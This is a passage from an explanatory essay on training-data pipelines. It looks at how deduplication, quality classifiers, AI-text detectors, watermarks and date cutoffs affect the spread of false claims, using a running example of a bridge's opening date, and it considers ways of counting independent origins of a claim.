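Developers can catch paraphrases by comparing meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed exact copies and then texts with a similarity above 0.92, which together cut its pool by 11.6%. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which applies the method to individual claims, found that MinHash missed paraphrased pairs in its training set, so it also removed claims whose similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.70.

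*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites earlier research in which near-copies added to a model's memorization at 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), Kazdan, Levi and colleagues suggest that this difference shrinks as models improve. They altered 1,000 documents by adding typos, dropping words, changing capitals or translating them, and computed how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated documents. In stronger models, they were much more alike. Kazdan and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, but a translation changes far more words than most paraphrases do, so the result probably applies to them too.

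They also measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in a deduplicated corpus of about 190 million documents derived from FineWeb. Beyond roughly 10 million documents, close neighbours became common much faster as the corpus grew. In a corpus written entirely by models, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that size. A large corpus can therefore contain many restatements that MinHash did not remove, and AI text seems to add them at smaller corpus sizes.

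Removing the paraphrases can also remove independent reports of the same event, because those have similar meanings too. Two short pages that differ only in the year a bridge opened may have almost the same embedding. If a loose threshold put all 54 remaining pages about the bridge in one cluster, and the program kept one at random, only the false date would survive 17 times out of 18. A strict threshold would protect the independent reports, but it would also leave most of the paraphrases. No threshold reliably separates the two, because pages can have the same meaning whether or not their writers checked the records.

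### What a quality score measures

After deduplication, many developers use a classifier to score each page. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus selected from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching school pupils. They trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, applied it to the whole corpus, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed 92% of the text, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online account of the project. Models trained on the remaining pages did much better on knowledge tests, and scores on one set of science questions rose from 46% to 57%.

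A page can have educational value and still give the wrong date. *CORTEX* includes factual accuracy in its comparison of pipelines and marks two well-known ones, DCLM and C4, as not assessing it. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the low-quality lines left in FineWeb, and the largest groups were grammatical errors, poor formatting and incomplete sentences. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a classifier trained on ratings that covered accuracy as well as clarity, grammar and depth. Such a classifier may reject claims that contradict common knowledge, but it can't tell from the page alone whether a bridge dates from 1890 or 1894, because both years are plausible.

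*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether presentation alone changes the score. A language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, and three classifiers then scored both versions.

| Classifier | Average rise after rewriting | Average score, original pages | Average score, rewritten pages |
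|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of the pages passed the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewriting. In the FineWeb-Edu tests, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. This shows that the classifiers give higher scores to a style that language models produce easily. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had no rewrites by people to compare, so they could not tell whether AI authorship itself raised the scores. The model may also have made some pages clearer.

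A classifier could learn a more direct preference from the examples developers choose to train it. The Olmo 3 classifier learned to separate ordinary web pages from four collections of good examples. One of these, ELI5, consists of explanations by Reddit users, but language models wrote most of the text in the other three. Such a classifier very likely scores text somewhat higher for sounding like a chatbot, though the *Olmo 3* report does not test this.

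Research on search engines suggests that training examples can have a strong effect on a model. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a search model trained on human-written passages strongly favored human text, but the same model came to favor AI text when trained on an AI-written version of those passages.

A bias in the score also affects how often a page appears. Olmo 3's developers repeat high-scoring documents, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same approach. A polished AI paraphrase of the careless page could therefore count several times, while a plain list of dates from the town records might fall below the threshold. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which fixed rules clean most of the text to avoid bias introduced by models, but those rules don't check dates either.

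### How much new text comes from models

The estimates of about 24% and 10% for web pages containing AI text cover all the pages in a crawl, many of which are older than ChatGPT. The share among new pages is higher and is a better guide to what future corpora will add.

Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran three AI-text detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl published between January 2020 and March 2026. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), 35.9% of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. Pew Research Center's figure of over a third comes only from the 10–15% of pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random sample. For comparison, Pew cites the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues obtained in 2026 from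 Internet Archive data.

| Source | Pages covered | Method | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for their errors | 24% (33% if only in English) |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | One detector, uncorrected | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | One detector, uncorrected | Over a third |
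| Graphite | New English articles, to March 2026 | Three detectors | About half |

A third to a half is therefore a fair estimate for new English pages. Pages in other languages have less AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate 17% for pages with no English. They also estimate 29.5% for .com addresses, about five times their figure for .edu and .gov.

Graphite found that AI's share had stopped rising only among new articles and lists, so its result may be compatible with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth has accelerated. If AI's share of new pages had stopped rising everywhere, its share of all pages should grow more and more slowly. But Visokay and colleagues found that almost four fifths of the increase came from the least connected sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. AI text could still be spreading quickly there, or owners could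 be rewriting old pages with it.

The two studies of all pages also set the same detector differently. The Next Web reports that Pew used Open Pangram, which was also the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study. Pew flagged 1.1% of .com pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's setting therefore appears stricter, so it would miss more AI pages and give a lower estimate.

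### Detectors, watermarks and dates

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) divides AI-text detectors into two main kinds. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others use language models to measure statistical features of a text, such as how predictable its words are. Neither kind compares the text with any outside source.

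Suppose a developer runs a detector on a million pages, 30% of them AI-written. If the detector finds 90% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it misses 30,000 of the 300,000 AI pages and discards 7,000 of the 700,000 human ones. The other rows below use error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured or that follow from their figures.

| Detector | AI pages found | Human pages wrongly flagged | AI pages missed | Human pages discarded |
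|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 30,000 | 7,000 |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 84,000 | 31,500 |
| Pangram 4 | About 87% | 0.01% | 39,000 | 70 |

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a standard test. On real web pages from before 2022, the rate was several times higher, and on pages that mixed English with another language it reached 28.5%. The false alarms clustered on certain sites, so the detector was probably reacting to page templates. A developer using it as a filter might lose whole sites, including the only site with an independent report.

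Pangram 4, a commercial product from the same company, did far better, flagging only 2 of 20,100 old pages. But it is priced by the word, so running it on a corpus of trillions of words would be expensive. The detection rates for AI pages are also uncertain, because they come from a benchmark of mostly 2023 models.

Agreement between detectors can also mislead when they make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram, so using both would have counted some evidence twice. They paired Open Pangram with Binoculars, a statistical detector. The two wrongly flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent.

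Even a good detector only partly solves the problem with the bridge. With the example's error rates, it would remove about 27 of the 30 AI paraphrases, but the false date would still outnumber the true one, 24 pages to 3. The detector would be just as likely to remove an AI-written page that gave the right year. It might also remove an independent report by an archivist who had checked the records and then used a chatbot to improve the prose, because Visokay and colleagues' definition of AI text includes human text that a model has edited.

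Developers of image models already remove AI-generated images. In *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), removing these and duplicates reduced a collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. Penedo and colleagues list no filter for AI-generated text among the steps for FineWeb, and the account of web data in *Olmo 3* doesn't include one either. Hugging Face, which developed FineWeb, says it knew of no foolproof way to detect AI text, so it counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". It found a steep rise in crawls after early 2023. Small models trained on the recent crawls did not do noticeably worse, so Hugging Face had little reason to remove the text. Its tests would not have shown whether the models had learned more false claims.

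A watermark is a hidden signal that a model's developer adds to its output. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 from the favoured half. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts, so anyone with the key can be fairly sure that the model wrote a text with that many. Checking for watermarks could produce far fewer false alarms than judging by style. But it works only for models whose developers add them, someone running an open model can switch the watermark off, and thorough rewriting weakens it. A watermark also can't be used to tell whether the text is true.

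A date cutoff is the simplest way to exclude AI text. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a test for detectors, uses only human text published before 2022, and the *Wieszcz-XIX* corpus stops at 1918. Publication dates are often missing, but crawl dates are a reliable substitute, because a page in a 2021 snapshot must have existed by then. But a cutoff also removes everything people have learned since. A corpus that ended in 2021 would keep most of the articles that misread the opioid letter and the books that mention the Brazilian aardvark. It would contain no warning about "vegetative electron microscopy", whose first known critic wrote in November 2022. In the bridge example, a cutoff would remove all 30 AI paraphrases and still leave a lead of 7 to 1, even if all the human pages were old enough to stay.

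### Different traces in the two loops

Human and machine copying leave different evidence, and a method that works for one often fails for the other.

| | Claims that people copy | Claims that language models repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that often remains | References or links, dates, authors' names | Typical wording, sometimes a watermark |
| Evidence that is often missing | Any sign in the style that the writer copied | A source, or one that exists |
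| What an investigator can establish | Where the claim came from and how it changed | That a model probably wrote the page |

Leung and Greenberg could follow references to the original papers, so they needed no information about style. A style detector would have flagged nothing unusual in the 439 articles that misused the opioid letter. A detector can flag a page as AI-written, but it does not show which training texts led the model to state the claim, or whether any did. Any reference on the page may be invented, and the user may have left out links when pasting the answer.

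Cleaning removes much of the evidence about human copying. FineWeb stores each page's text, web address, crawl date and location in the Common Crawl archive, but has no field for the page's links, so a sentence that linked to the town records usually loses its source. The wording survives, which makes the stored text better evidence of whether a model wrote it than of where its claims came from. An investigator can still use the archive location to retrieve the original page and its links, but a model trained on the text cannot.

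Some pages leave neither kind of evidence, such as those where a person reworded a chatbot's answer. As more people do this, detectors will increasingly underestimate how much web text depends on models.

### Tracing claims and counting origins

All these filters keep or remove documents or passages. To find a woozle, someone has to group the pages that make a claim and work out which of them copied it.

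Search tools have made the first step easier. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that in 2021 researchers looking for harmful content could examine only 1% of a crawl's files because they lacked the hardware. The paper presents a search index built for FineWeb. With such an index, an investigator could search for the bridge, sort the pages by crawl date, and open the archived versions of the earliest ones to look for links. The earliest copy in the corpus may not be the original, because the crawler may have found the original late, a filter may have removed it, or Common Crawl may never have had it. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes one of Common Crawl's engineers describing the share of the web the archive covers as "very, very small".

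Like a keyword filter, this search starts from a known claim. A developer can use it to check a few hundred claims about drug doses, but not to find every woozle in a corpus of billions of pages.

Removing or labelling sources requires less work. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a model for European languages, describes blocking some unsafe or low-quality sites after reviewing the 300 most common domains in each language. It cites falsehoods from Russian state media as a reason for further filtering. But as with the Pravda network, blocking or labelling a site does not affect copies of its claims on more trusted sites.

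Counting origins instead of pages would address the problem more directly. For the bridge, all 150 pages with the false date would count as one origin and the three independent reports as three, so the true date would lead by 3 to 1. To count this way, developers would need to keep the information that deduplication normally discards. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, marks near-duplicate paragraphs and leaves them in place so users can decide what to do with them. *Fine PT-PT Web* has an option to keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster. These records show which texts are alike but not which came first, and they miss most paraphrases.

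Shared mistakes could help with those. Three historians who all write 1894 may agree because the bridge opened in 1894. Pages that all give the same wrong year, misspell the engineer's name the same way and omit the same qualification are much more likely to have a common origin. Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in references this way. However, the method requires some independent knowledge of the mistakes, and it is weaker for AI text because two copies of the same model can make the same mistake without either page copying the other.

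Developers also have to decide how much weight to give partly dependent pages, such as an article by a journalist who read the careless page and then telephoned the town hall. Greenberg made such judgements for 242 papers by reading them, but no one can read 9.7 billion documents. Counting origins may be more practical when a chatbot searches the web, because the software then compares perhaps ten pages on one question, with their links still intact. But the software that Metales and colleagues used to group suspected copies worked worst on rewordings with invented details. An AI paraphrase that adds a made-up engineer and gives no source would look to such software much like a fourth independent report.
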